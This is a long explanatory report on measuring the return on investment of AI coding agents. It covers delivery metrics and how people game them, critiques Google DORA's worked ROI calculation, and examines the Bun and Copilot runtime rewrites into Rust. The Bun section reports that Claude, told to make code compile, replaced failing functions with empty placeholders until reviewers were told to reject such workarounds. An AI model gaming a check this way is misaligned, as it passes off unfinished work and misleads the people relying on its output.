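# Measuring the return on investment of AI coding agents

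## What return on investment means for coding agents

An AI coding agent is a program that carries out a software task from a written instruction. It searches the existing code, plans a change, edits files, runs tests and tries again when they fail. Return on investment (ROI) is the standard financial measure of whether spending pays off, and companies that have bought coding agents now want to know the ROI of those agents. The arithmetic is simple, but the value is hard to estimate because software work involves many things that can be counted (lines, changes, versions, hours) and hardly any of them has a price.

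The software consultant James Shore, in *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?*, cites a chief information officer with 170 people in his organisation who measured a 2.1-fold rise in productivity. The organisation's heaviest users each spent $21,000 a month on tokens, the units of text that AI models read and write and by which vendors usually bill. Whether the rise justifies that spending depends on what the productivity figure measured.

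### What an agent does

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model running in a loop, with access to tools, that aims to complete a given goal. The model receives the task and produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, to open a file or run a command, for example. Software around the model runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model makes no further requests.

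Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, gives the example of an agent told to fix the failing tests in a file of login code. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the file and its tests, edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The job ends with a one-line report, the number of tokens used and their cost, which is about three cents in Anthropic's sample output for a job of this kind.

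Autocomplete, the older kind of AI coding tool, suggests the next line or block while a developer types. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, such inline assistants see only the current file, whereas an agent can work across a whole project. Autocomplete also leaves the developer to handle surrounding chores listed in GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, such as describing each change and getting it reviewed. With an agent, a developer can assign a written bug report and leave. GitHub's agent then works on the task, proposes a change and requests the developer's review.

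A developer using autocomplete is at the keyboard the whole time, so the time the task takes is roughly the time the person spends. With an agent the two can differ, which matters for measurement. An agent may work for forty minutes on a job that takes five minutes of the user's time, or it may finish in five minutes and leave the user with forty minutes of checking.

Coding agents have spread quickly. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, for traces left by agents. They estimated that 22% to 29% of projects had adopted agents by February 2026.

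### From request to repair

Suppose the customers of an invoicing program ask for a button that exports their invoices to a spreadsheet. Someone records the request, and someone else approves it. A developer or an agent opens a branch, which is an isolated copy of the code, and saves the work there as commits, which are recorded sets of edits. The next step is a pull request, a proposal to bring those edits into the main project. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that colleagues can discuss the edits line by line while automated checks build the program and run its tests. Once the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges the change. Customers get the button in the next release, which is the next version the team makes available to them.

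A month later, a customer in another country finds that the dates in the export are wrong, and a developer has to drop other work to fix them. A year later, a library update breaks the export altogether. Fixing these problems is maintenance, and it continues for as long as the button exists.

Most ways of timing software work measure the time between two points on this path. Time-to-prototype runs from the decision to build something to a first version that people can try, which may come before anyone has reviewed the code. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's preferred measure of speed, idea-to-customer time, which runs from the first planning until customers have the result. Change lead time, as Harvey defines it in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, runs from the commit until the change goes into production, the live system that users depend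 on. An agent could halve the time it takes to write code and leave change lead time the same, since much of the writing comes before the commit. Change lead time could even go up if reviewers fall behind.

Writing code also takes up less of a developer's day than outsiders tend to assume. Houck and colleagues put it at about 15% on average, or 25–30% with testing and debugging. They set this against a well-known result that AI cut the time for certain coding tasks by up to 56%. A cut that large to coding time would save about 8% of the day. Agents also test and debug, so they can affect more of the day than the tools behind that result, but even the same cut to the full 30% would save about 17%. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* argues that the real delays are elsewhere, in product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release procedures. Faster coding then leaves more half-finished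 work waiting at those steps.

### What goes into the sum

The DORA team at Google, which studies how organisations deliver software, uses the textbook formula in Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026):

ROI = (value − investment) / investment

A company that spends $100,000 and gets $150,000 of value has a return of 50%.

The most direct benefit is developers' saved time, which Google prices as the cost of extra staff the company no longer needs to hire. Saved time has value only if people use it. Other benefits are revenue from features that reach customers sooner and any reduction in downtime, though downtime can increase if AI-assisted changes fail more often. A company might also count products it would never have built without the agent, but these are the hardest to value because nobody knows what they would have cost or whether anyone would have paid for them.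 Companies also risk counting the same benefit twice, since an hour saved can replace an hour of hiring or go into a new feature, but probably can't fully do both.

The investment includes licences, tokens, training and infrastructure. Google also counts a temporary fall in productivity while people learn the new way of working. It mentions the extra hours spent reviewing more code and the cost of ongoing upkeep, but doesn't put a price on either.

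Leaving out maintenance may be the more serious omission. Shore's *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* uses a simple model in which every month of coding creates ten days of maintenance in the following year and five days in each year after that. On those figures, a team spends more than half its time on maintenance after about two and a half years. In the model, the team gets an agent at the start of the fourth year. If the agent doubles output, and each month's worth of output also takes twice as long to maintain, the team is back at its old productivity in about five months. If the code is as easy to maintain as before, the gain still runs out after 19 months, because there is twice as much new code to maintain. The inputs are Shore's guess at what a crowd of developers would answer, and he points out that an agent that speeds up maintenance itself would change the results. But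 the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and a calculation that stops after a year can miss most of the added maintenance.

### What there is to measure

Few companies can observe value directly, so they fall back on signals from along the path. The table sets out the main candidates.

| Metric | What it captures | What it misses | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-prototype | Elapsed time from the decision to build until there is a first version to try | The work of making that version fit for customers, and all later maintenance | Call a thin demo a prototype, or start the clock late |
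| Time per task | Hours spent on one defined piece of work | Other people's review time; whether the task was worth doing | Choose tasks that suit the agent; leave out time spent checking its output |
| Pull requests merged | The flow of changes accepted into the project | The size, quality and usefulness of each change | Split one change into five; merge without review |
| Releases | How often users get a new version | What the new version contains | Ship trivial versions |
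| Change failure rate | The share of changes put into production that degrade the service and need repair | How bad each failure was; code that works but is hard to alter | Define failure narrowly; add many tiny, safe changes |
| Recovery time | How long it takes to restore service after a failed change | How often failures happen | Log the failure late, or close it early |
| Rework | The share of deployments (changes put into production) that are unplanned responses to an incident | Repairs before release, and repairs that the team puts off | Label repairs as planned work |
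| Review hours | Human time spent checking proposed changes | How carefully anyone read them | Approve without reading |
| Reported workload | Effort, interruptions and strain as developers experience them | Actual hours; people can misjudge their own time | Let staff know which answer management wants |

Change failure rate, recovery time, rework and deployment frequency, which is closely related to the release count, all come from DORA's set of delivery metrics. DORA added rework, the newest of the four, in 2024, after its researchers began to suspect that change failure rate was a proxy for the amount of repair work a team had to do.

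The table omits lines of code because almost nobody in the field defends them as a measure. One interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) worked at an organisation where AI-generated code went from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, but could not put a monetary value on any of it. Shore objects that a feature written in 1,000 lines is cheaper to maintain than the same feature written in 10,000, so a rising count may well be a bad sign.

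Merged pull requests are a less reliable measure than they look, because the person who judged and accepted the work is often its author. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 pull requests by Claude Code users on public GitHub. Authors had merged 95% of these themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Many of these developers were working in their own repositories, so the figures would be different at a company that requires a second reviewer. Even there, the number of merged pull requests wouldn't measure the size or value of the work.

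Any of these numbers becomes less reliable once people's standing depends on it. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, and Harvey puts it first in a list of pitfalls. A recent example is Meta's internal leaderboards for token use, which rewarded employees for adding to the company's costs. CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, reports that the leaderboards spurred employees to use 73.7 trillion tokens in about thirty days, and that Meta is now imposing caps.

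Houck and colleagues are less worried about gaming a metric, provided that the trick is itself useful. One Microsoft organisation gave new hires a trivial first pull request to improve its figures for how soon newcomers contribute. Those hires made 23% more pull requests in their first year than a control group, apparently because they had to set up their tools and learn the team's habits even for a trivial change. The result is encouraging, but the long-term benefit is again measured in pull requests.

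The signals can also conflict. In the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20%, while 78% of developers reported feeling burned out. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,989 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. In it, 86% were satisfied with Copilot, yet around 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.34, so satisfaction, though worth measuring, is a poor proxy for time saved.

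Most specialists therefore recommend using several measures together, chosen so that cheating on one shows up in another. Microsoft divides pull requests by incidents, so a team that ships faster but causes more incidents doesn't score higher. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) proposes adding the cost of each agent task and the frequency of human corrections. *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) argues for measuring more than activity, because when activity rises and performance doesn't, the effort may have shifted to someone else.

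### Compared with what?

Even a perfect metric records only what happened. To credit an agent with a gain, one also needs the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have produced in the same period without it.

Suppose a team of ten merges 100 pull requests a month, adopts an agent, and six months later merges 130, a rise of 30%. In the meantime it has also hired two developers and moved from a difficult payments system to some simple internal pages. If the new hires work at the team's old rate, the twelve developers would have merged 120 without the agent, so the gain from the agent is about 8% (130 against 120). If the easier work would also have raised everyone's output by a tenth, the team would have merged 132 without the agent, which means the agent slightly reduced output. But new hires often slow a team down at first, in which case the 8% estimate is too low.

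Nobody can observe how the same work would have gone without the AI tool, so every study has to estimate it. In randomized trials, researchers randomly assign the tool to some developers or tasks and use the rest for comparison. In other studies, they compare developers' work before and after adoption, ideally alongside that of developers whose tools did not change. In surveys, developers estimate the difference themselves.

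All of the substitutes have flaws. Hua notes that participants in trials know someone is studying them, and they often leave the assigned tool unused or work on tasks the researchers chose. Outside trials, selection effects distort the results because the people or tasks measured differ from those left out. Early adopters may be more experienced than other developers, and if they save their hardest problems for the strongest model, that model will look worse than it is.

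Hua avoided some of these problems by studying an unplanned loss of access. In June 2026 a US export control order cut off all access to the model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua compared 297 of its users with 8,908 developers who used an older model, Opus 4.8, and never used Fable 5. Having Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. The study compares two models, so it doesn't measure whether having an agent at all is worth the money. There was also little room for improvement, because the Fable 5 users were already getting about 93% of their pull requests merged within a week before the model came out.

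## A worked return calculation from Google's DORA team

The 2026 ROI report from Google's DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) team applies the ROI formula to an imaginary company and lists every input, so anyone can redo the calculation. Gene Kim, who worked on the group's original research in 2013, writes in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that the group joined Google Cloud in 2018.

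Google sells AI models and coding tools, so it has an interest in the answer. DORA wrote the return report with a Google Cloud consulting team called delta, and the report invites readers to contact that team. *How to unlock true ROI in software development* (Löbbert-Passing and Dong, 2026), written by two of the report's authors, presents the findings on a page that also advertises Google's Gemini Enterprise. This is a good reason to check how the result changes with different inputs, though it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

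### The sample company

The company has 500 technical staff. Each costs $176,000 a year including taxes, benefits and overheads, for a total of $88 million a year. Its software earns $100 million a year. The staff put changes into production 50 times a year and release 50 new features.

Google then assumes that AI saves each person 12.5% of their working time, or an hour in an eight-hour day. Deployments and features both rise from 50 to 56 a year, and the share of deployments that fail rises from 5% to 6%.

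| Item | Sum | First-year amount |
|---|---|---|
| Saved time | 500 × $176,000 × 12.5% | $11,000,000 |
| Revenue from extra features | 6 × 33% × 0.5% × $100,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Added downtime | (50 × 5% − 56 × 6%) × 4 hours × $100,000 | −$344,000 |
| Total value | | $11,646,000 |
| Licences, usage fees and training | 500 × ($250 + $80 + $9,600) | $4,965,000 |
| Infrastructure | | $100,000 |
| Productivity dip | $88,000,000 × 15% × 3/12 | $3,300,000 |
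| Total investment | | $8,365,000 |

The return is therefore ($11,646,000 − $8,365,000) / $8,365,000, or 39%. These results agree with the report's appendix. Dividing the investment by the value gives a payback period of 0.72 years, or between eight and nine months.

The features line is based on research suggesting that about a third of new features raise revenue. Google assumes each successful feature raises revenue by 0.5%, but admits that this figure is very hard to project.

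To estimate the cost of downtime, Google assumes that each failure lasts four hours and each hour costs $100,000. Expected downtime then rises from 10 hours a year to 13.44. The hourly cost is, if anything, pessimistic. Google suggests that a company could instead divide its software revenue by the number of hours in a year, which would give about $11,400 here. But the calculation also assumes that the company deploys only about once a week. If it deployed ten times as often, with the same failure rates and costs, the extra downtime would cost $3.44 million and the return would fall to about 2%. In practice, a team that deploys often makes smaller changes, which would probably cause smaller failures.

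AI licences ($125,000), usage fees ($40,000) and infrastructure ($100,000) together make up only about 3% of the total investment. Nearly all the rest is training and the productivity dip.

### The dip at the start

Google expects productivity to follow what it calls a J-curve, first falling below its old level and then rising above it. Löbbert-Passing and Dong give three reasons for the fall. People take time away from their normal work to learn the tools. They also have to check what the AI produces, which Google calls the "verification tax". And as code arrives faster, testing and approval fall behind until the company expands them.

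Budgeting for such a dip is sensible, but the size of this one is a guess. Google offers no measurement for the 15% or the three months, and it says the dip's depth and length are unpredictable. If the dip lasts six months instead of three, its cost doubles to $6.6 million and the return falls to almost zero.

The sample calculation may also count some of the gain too early. Google subtracts a 15% productivity loss for the first three months but counts a 12.5% time saving for all twelve. If the 15% is the gross loss from learning, before any saving, then staff are only 2.5% less productive in those months and the calculation is fine. But Google describes the dip as a fall in productivity below the starting level, which sounds like a net figure. In that case, the savings should start only in the fourth month, which would make them worth $8.25 million and the return 6%.

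Google warns that AI projects often fail because managers mistake the dip for failure and withdraw funding. That may well be true, but in the first few months a temporary dip looks the same as a permanent loss. A company that keeps funding a project therefore also needs to decide in advance how long it will wait for a recovery.

### How the return changes with the inputs

Each row below changes only one thing in Google's sample calculation, except the last two, which use multipliers that Google suggests for pessimistic and optimistic scenarios.

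| Change to the sample | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| No revenue from extra features | 27% |
| Saved time counted only after the dip | 6% |
| Dip lasts six months | 0% |
| Saved time of 8.77% (42 minutes a day) | 0% |
| Saved time of 40 minutes a day | −5% |
| Saved time of 150 minutes a day | 236% |
| Usage fees of $6,642 per person a year | 0% |
| Usage fees of $10,000 per person a year | −13% |
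| Value × 0.8, costs × 1.5 | −26% |
| Value × 1.2, costs × 0.8 | 109% |

The 40 and 150 minutes are the lowest and highest published estimates of saved time that Google found. The same company could therefore calculate that it is losing 5% of its money or more than tripling it, depending on which estimate it uses. The calculation can't show which estimate is right, because the user enters the saved time, so a company that hasn't measured its own savings is in effect assuming the result.

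Google's 12.5% could be too high for many companies, although Google calls it conservative and it is towards the low end of the range. Google cites Stanford research on tens of thousands of engineers, which found productivity gains of 35–40% on simple tasks in new projects but often 10% or less on complex work in old code. A 10% gain in productivity means that the same work takes about 9.1% less time, which would give the sample company a return of about 3%. A smaller gain could easily make the return negative.

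Houck and colleagues at Microsoft estimate that developers spend 25–30% of the day on coding, testing and debugging. To save an hour a day from those activities alone, AI would have to cut the time they take by 40–50%. That is possible, and AI can also help with documents and planning. But the 500 staff in Google's example include product managers, designers and others as well as developers, and the calculated return depends on all of them saving the hour. If three in ten save nothing and the rest save an hour, the return is roughly zero.

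Asking developers how much time they save may not give a reliable figure. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in one year. The tools probably didn't become that much less useful, since the models improved over the same period. Developers may have become better at noticing the time they spend on corrections, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of developers. A company that used this survey to estimate time saved could have reached opposite conclusions about its return in consecutive years.

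The other sensitive input is the usage fee. The sample allows $80 per person a year for tokens and similar charges. The return reaches zero at $6,642 a year, about $550 a month. The heaviest users in the organisation that Shore describes, at $21,000 a month, would pass that annual figure within ten days. They are extreme cases, but $80 a year is far too low for at least some people who work with agents.

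Google expects low fees because the price of querying a model fell by a factor of 280 between November 2022 and October 2024, and it concludes that this cost is "approaching zero". But the bill also depends on the number of queries, and an agent can make dozens in a single task. Developers may also choose more expensive models as they give agents harder work.

### What a saved hour is worth

Saved time makes up $11 million of the $11.6 million of value, but the company does not receive that amount in cash. Google advises companies not to cut staff because it says cuts damage morale and lose knowledge. It expects them to put the time into other work, so it values the time as avoided hiring. An eighth of 500 people's time equals the full-time work of about 62 people, so the $11 million is real money only for a company that would otherwise have hired 62 more people. The sample calculation breaks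 even at about 44 avoided hires. A company with no plans to hire would still gain something from the extra work, but it would need another way to value it.

The sample contains one such price, which is far lower. Staff who released 50 features a year could release about six more with 12.5% of their time freed, which is the increase Google assumes. Those six features bring in $990,000. If the saved hours produce these features, Google has valued the same hours twice, first at $11 million and then at about a tenth of that.

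Google warns against counting a benefit two or three times and gives this case as its example, but it keeps both items because "reality is not as clear cut". Keeping both is partly defensible, since a team might avoid a few hires and also release a few more features.

Correcting the double counting by removing the feature revenue lowers the return only to 27%. Removing the avoided hiring instead leaves a value of $646,000 after downtime, and the company loses 92% of its investment. That second result is too pessimistic, because a good feature earns money for years and technical staff do much besides building features. Still, the gap between 27% and −92% comes entirely from how one values the same saved hours. Google values them at the cost of the labour, but the company gains that much only if the extra work is worth at least as much as the wages.

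Google generally answers such objections by calling the calculator a "high-uncertainty estimate" meant to start a conversation. It concedes that a finance chief may challenge the link between deployments and revenue, and it tells users to set any item they doubt to zero. That works well for the small items but not for saved time, which accounts for almost all of the estimated value.

Google also leaves out some possible benefits. Replacing a developer can cost one and a half to two times their annual salary, so a tool that improves retention could save a lot of money. Google considers the link between the tools and retention too variable to include, and it omits extra sales from happier customers for a similar reason. A company with good evidence for either benefit could reasonably include it.

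### Review, upkeep and later years

The first-year profit of $3.28 million equals 3.7% of staff costs, or about 18 minutes per person per day. AI would wipe out that profit if it created that much extra work that the company didn't count.

Review is the most obvious example of such work. Google says the saved time should be net of the time people spend checking AI output, and a careful company could measure it that way. But someone who estimates their own savings may not know how long a colleague spent reviewing the result. Google suggests that heavy review will lead to fewer deployments, but deployments rise by 12% in the sample calculation, so this indirect measure adds no cost.

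Google similarly expects neglected maintenance to appear as more failed changes and slower recovery. Some of it will, but code can run without failing and still take twice as long to change. Maintenance is a large cost to leave to indirect signals, since Google notes in its own summary that running software costs far more than building it. The sample calculation also covers only one year, so it would miss most of the extra maintenance in Shore's model.

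Counting only one year also understates AI's return in one respect, because the dip should happen only once. If the company pays for the same training in the second year and nothing else changes, its investment falls to $5.07 million and its return rises to 130%. Google expects gains to "accelerate exponentially" from the second year but cites no evidence. Whether the second year is better or worse than the first depends mostly on maintenance.

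### The survey behind the inputs

The assumptions that deployments will rise and that more of them will fail come from DORA's survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. DORA scored each respondent's AI adoption based on how much they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve.

DORA then looked at software delivery throughput, which combines deployment frequency, change lead time and recovery time, and instability, which combines change failure rate and rework. Among otherwise similar people, those with higher adoption scores reported both higher throughput and higher instability.

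The throughput result reversed the one from 2024, when DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption went with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. DORA suggests that people have since learned where AI is useful, organisations have adjusted and the models have improved. Its lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see throughput improve first, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

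Google treats the higher instability as part of the J-curve, and therefore as temporary. The survey only weakly supports this, since respondents who used AI had been using it for a median of 16 months, far longer than the three-month dip in the sample calculation. A company might go through several successive dips as tools and working habits keep changing, but then it should budget for more than one.

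DORA found no sign that the harm that usually goes with unstable delivery was smaller where AI adoption was higher. Instability still went with worse product performance and more burnout. DORA tested this because some people argue that instability matters less when AI lets a team fix its mistakes quickly.

None of these results shows that AI caused the difference. Suppose a team uses AI heavily and skips some tests to meet a hard deadline. Its members will report high adoption, frequent releases and many failures, even if AI caused none of the failures. Cause and effect could also run the other way. Someone whose team delivers software smoothly may come to trust AI more, and trust is part of the adoption score.

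DORA tries to deal with this by diagramming what it thinks causes what, then adjusting for factors that could distort the comparison. But it can only adjust for things the survey asked about, and each person answered only once, so nobody can tell whether adoption or instability came first. The answers are also people's own estimates. For failure rates, DORA asked respondents roughly what percentage of changes went wrong instead of using deployment records. It recruited many of them through blog posts, emails and social media, which probably attracts people with a particular interest in the subject.

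In 2024, DORA wrote of the "effects" of AI adoption. In 2025, it switched to "comparisons" to avoid giving false assurance about causes. But in its return report a year later, it again called higher instability a negative effect of adopting AI.

The survey also supports, at most, the direction of the changes in the calculator, not their size. Google's figures of 12% more deployments and a failure rate that rises by a fifth are assumptions. DORA reports its results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. AI adoption had a stronger association with individual effectiveness than with instability, but this doesn't support Google's inference that developers gain more time than they lose to failures. Individual effectiveness is a person's own rating of how effective and accomplished they feel at work, instability is about deployments that go wrong, and a difference in standard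 deviations between the two can't be converted into a difference in hours.

The results are also harder to apply to buying agents, because 61% of the respondents had never used AI in an agent mode. They mostly describe people who used chat and autocomplete. A later edition might have shown whether agents change the pattern, but Google has decided to stop running the annual survey, as the technology journalist Jennifer Riggins discusses with Coelho (2026) in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*. Riggins notes that the 2024 and 2025 questions are still public, so a company can ask its own developers the same questions and compare the answers with its deployment records.

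## Time to a first working version in two large rewrites

Users of Google's return calculator have to supply their own figure for saved time. Accounts of two projects from 2026 are more concrete, giving durations, token bills and who did what. In both projects, engineers used coding agents to translate a large working program into the programming language Rust.

Software companies used to avoid rewrites. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites a 2000 essay in which Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. A rewrite takes engineers a long time and usually leaves customers with much the same product. If agents make rewrites cheap, more of them may be worth doing.

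### Bun

Bun is a tool for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. It was originally written in Zig, a language where programmers must release memory themselves. If they forget, the program leaks memory, and if they do it at the wrong time, it can crash. The Rust compiler rejects code with many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved its roughly 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days.

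Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and had a commercial interest in a good result. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which most companies couldn't have used at the time.

He began by discussing the rewrite with Claude for about three hours, which produced a guide for translating Zig into Rust. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. About 50 automated workflows then did the work, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. Typically one copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the change, so that the first copy's reasoning wouldn't influence them.

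Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output, and when something went wrong he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. After he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

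| Milestone | Date in 2026 | Days from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | May 3 | 0 |
| Each of six platforms has passed the full test suite at least once | May 11 | 8 |
| All six pass together, and Sumner merges the code | May 14 | 11 |
| Anthropic ships Claude Code with the Rust version of Bun inside | June 17 | 45 |
| Bun 1.4, the first official Rust version, is still a preview | July 8 | 66 |

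The 11 days therefore end at the merge, when Sumner was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but not to release it. Time-to-prototype would be shorter, since parts of Bun ran before every test passed. The rewrite reached Claude Code users after 45 days, and customers waiting for an official release had to wait more than 66. All of these times are far less than a year, but the choice of endpoint can change the figure sixfold.

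Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux platform, the test suite had 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks, and Sumner reports that the team didn't skip or delete any.

Even so, the rewrite broke at least 19 things that had worked before. Most of these faults came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, one kind of internal check always runs in Zig, but its Rust equivalent is left out of the version that customers get. In one place the check included a necessary step, which was left out too. As a result, a feature that updates web pages during development failed for some users, although it still worked in the developers' test builds.

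The team had fixed all 19 faults by July 8. It had also completed 11 rounds of AI security review and set up a system that continuously feeds Bun unusual inputs, which led to about 15 more pull requests. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, though some of those fixes came from extra work after the translation, such as better tracking of memory leaks, and not from the change of language.

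The tokens used before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, though Anthropic probably paid less to run its own model. Sumner gives no figure for his own time, but 11 days would cost about $5,000 at the $176,000 a year that Google assumes for a technical employee. Even at several times that rate, his time would cost much less than the tokens.

### GitHub's Copilot runtime

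The Copilot runtime is the software around the model in GitHub's agent. It manages sessions, runs tools and sends requests to the model. GitHub wanted a version that could run inside other programs, which was difficult with the old one because it depended on Node.js, a separate system. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that the move to Rust took about 14.5 weeks and involved more than 800,000 lines of Rust code.

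GitHub replaced one component at a time, whereas Sumner had replaced everything at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, and according to Engineer's Codex the team shipped 135 releases during the migration. The product kept working as more of it moved to Rust, so there was no single day on which a first working version appeared. The 14.5 weeks measure the whole replacement, and someone could have tried the first Rust component much earlier, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Bun's 11 days.

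Stephen Toub of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, drove most of the project, and GitHub promoted it as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". But Jovanović, who used a similar headline himself, points out that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, adds that they also worked on the build process. Toub divided larger jobs among separate agent sessions, each with its own copy of the code, and used 15 sessions for one component.

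The team checked the new code throughout the rewrite with its existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole product. The average pull request contributed more than 6,000 lines of the final code, and Jovanović says no human read all 800,000 lines, so the team relied heavily on those tests. Moving one component at a time also helps when tests miss something, because a new fault probably comes from a recent change and the team can undo that change alone.

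Engineer's Codex reports that, by Toub's own accounting, the port cost around $120,000 in tokens and took roughly three weeks of his time. That work was spread over 14.5 weeks, so an agent's elapsed time can differ greatly from the hours a person puts in. At Google's rate, those three weeks would cost about $10,000, though an engineer of Toub's seniority costs much more.

His colleagues' time could easily exceed his own. If five of them each gave the project one day a week, they would have spent about 14.5 working weeks on it, nearly five times as much as Toub. Any repairs after the port would add to that total. In GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust runtime was 3 to 6 times faster as a separate process and 6 to 21 times faster inside another program. But running it inside another program was still optional in October, so ordinary users had probably tested that mode less.

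### The cost of doing it by hand

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite Bun by hand. That would have cost $528,000 at Google's rate, so the agents saved about $358,000 before any later repairs. Repairs in the eight weeks after the merge would have used up that saving only if about 13 engineers had worked on them full-time. If Sumner's estimate is roughly right, using agents was clearly cheaper than rewriting Bun by hand.

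Downie quotes Toub's estimate for the Copilot runtime, "a whole team of developers a year or two". This is much harder to turn into money, because three people for one year would cost $528,000, while eight people for two years would cost $2.8 million.

Nobody rewrote either program by hand for comparison. The engineer who led each project estimated how long that would have taken after the project had succeeded, and both engineers work for companies that sell coding agents. That might push the estimates up. But large software projects often take longer than their planners expect, so a team might have needed more time than estimated. A proper control group would require a set of similar programs, with agents assigned at random to some of them, and few companies would pay to do the same rewrite twice.

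Published rewrites are mostly successful ones, because a company whose agents produce a mess after a week will probably drop the project without reporting it. The engineers were also unusual. Sumner, for example, had written the first version of Bun by himself in a year, and someone who knew the program less well might not have noticed when Claude was going wrong.

Neither company would have paid for a manual rewrite, which is the bigger problem for a return calculation. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one by one. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) likewise describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. Google's method of valuing saved labour would count $528,000 as saved on Bun, even though Anthropic was never going to spend it.

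The benefit of the rewrite is whatever the Rust version is worth over the Zig one. Bun became 2–5% faster in Sumner's benchmarks and about 20% smaller on Linux and Windows. In a test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Some customers may care a lot about these improvements, but nobody has estimated their monetary value. It is therefore unknown whether the rewrite returned more than the roughly $170,000 it cost, though it probably cost much less than doing the same work by hand.

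### Why rewrites suit agents

In a rewrite, the old program is an exact specification. If an agent doesn't know what the new code should do with an odd input, it can read the old code or run it. Tests often exist already, and they show whether the new version behaves the same way. The work also divides easily. The first compile of Bun's new code produced about 16,000 errors, and Sumner could split them among 64 copies of Claude because each error had a location and it was clear when it had been fixed.

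The specification is useful only where people can see what it requires. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour, and Bun's 19 faults fit that description fairly well.

A new product has no old version to copy, so its makers have to decide what it should do, how it should feel to use and whether each part should exist, often by trial and error. Agents can still build one quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that an Anthropic team built Claude Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program, in about a week and a half. OpenAI describes a project that started from an empty repository and reached about a million lines of code in five months, with three engineers directing its agent Codex.

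Cowork took about as long as Bun's rewrite, but the two times are not directly comparable. Sumner had strong evidence that he had what he wanted once Bun passed its tests, whereas a new product like Cowork can pass every test its makers write and still be something nobody needs.

The Stanford research that Google cites found much larger gains on simple new code than on complex old code. The Bun rewrite might seem to conflict with this finding, because Bun was old and complex, yet by Sumner's estimate one person did three years' worth of work in 11 days, roughly a hundredfold gain.

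Part of the explanation is that a rewrite should keep all the behaviour the same, while ordinary work on old code has to change some of it without disturbing the rest. A developer who adds a feature to an old payments system, for example, may have no tests for either the behaviour being changed or the behaviour that must stay the same. The Stanford figures also describe broad groups of engineers, whereas Bun is one project that went well.

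*How to Quantify AI ROI in Software Engineering* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025) describes the Stanford research in more detail. Panels of 10 to 15 experts judged how long pieces of code would take to write, how complex they were and how easy they would be to maintain. The researchers trained a model to reproduce these judgments, then used it to compare 46 teams that used AI with 46 similar teams that didn't. By July 2025 the median gain was about 10%. The AI models used for the two rewrites came later, so the typical gain may well be higher now.

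Teams with cleaner code gained more. Denisov-Blanch scored each team's code on qualities such as tests, documentation and structure, and this score accounted for about 40% of the variation in gains. Bun's very large test suite would have helped its score. The measure is experimental, though. Good teams may also both keep their code clean and use AI well, so a company can't assume that tidying its code will produce the same gain.

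Denisov-Blanch also describes a 350-person team that merged 14% more pull requests in the four months after adopting AI than in the four months before. The team had to redo about 2.5 times as much recent code as before, and its useful output hardly changed. Timing the work only up to the merge would have shown an improvement. For Bun, we can at least check what happened after the merge, and there were few faults for a program of that size.

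### What a faster prototype is worth

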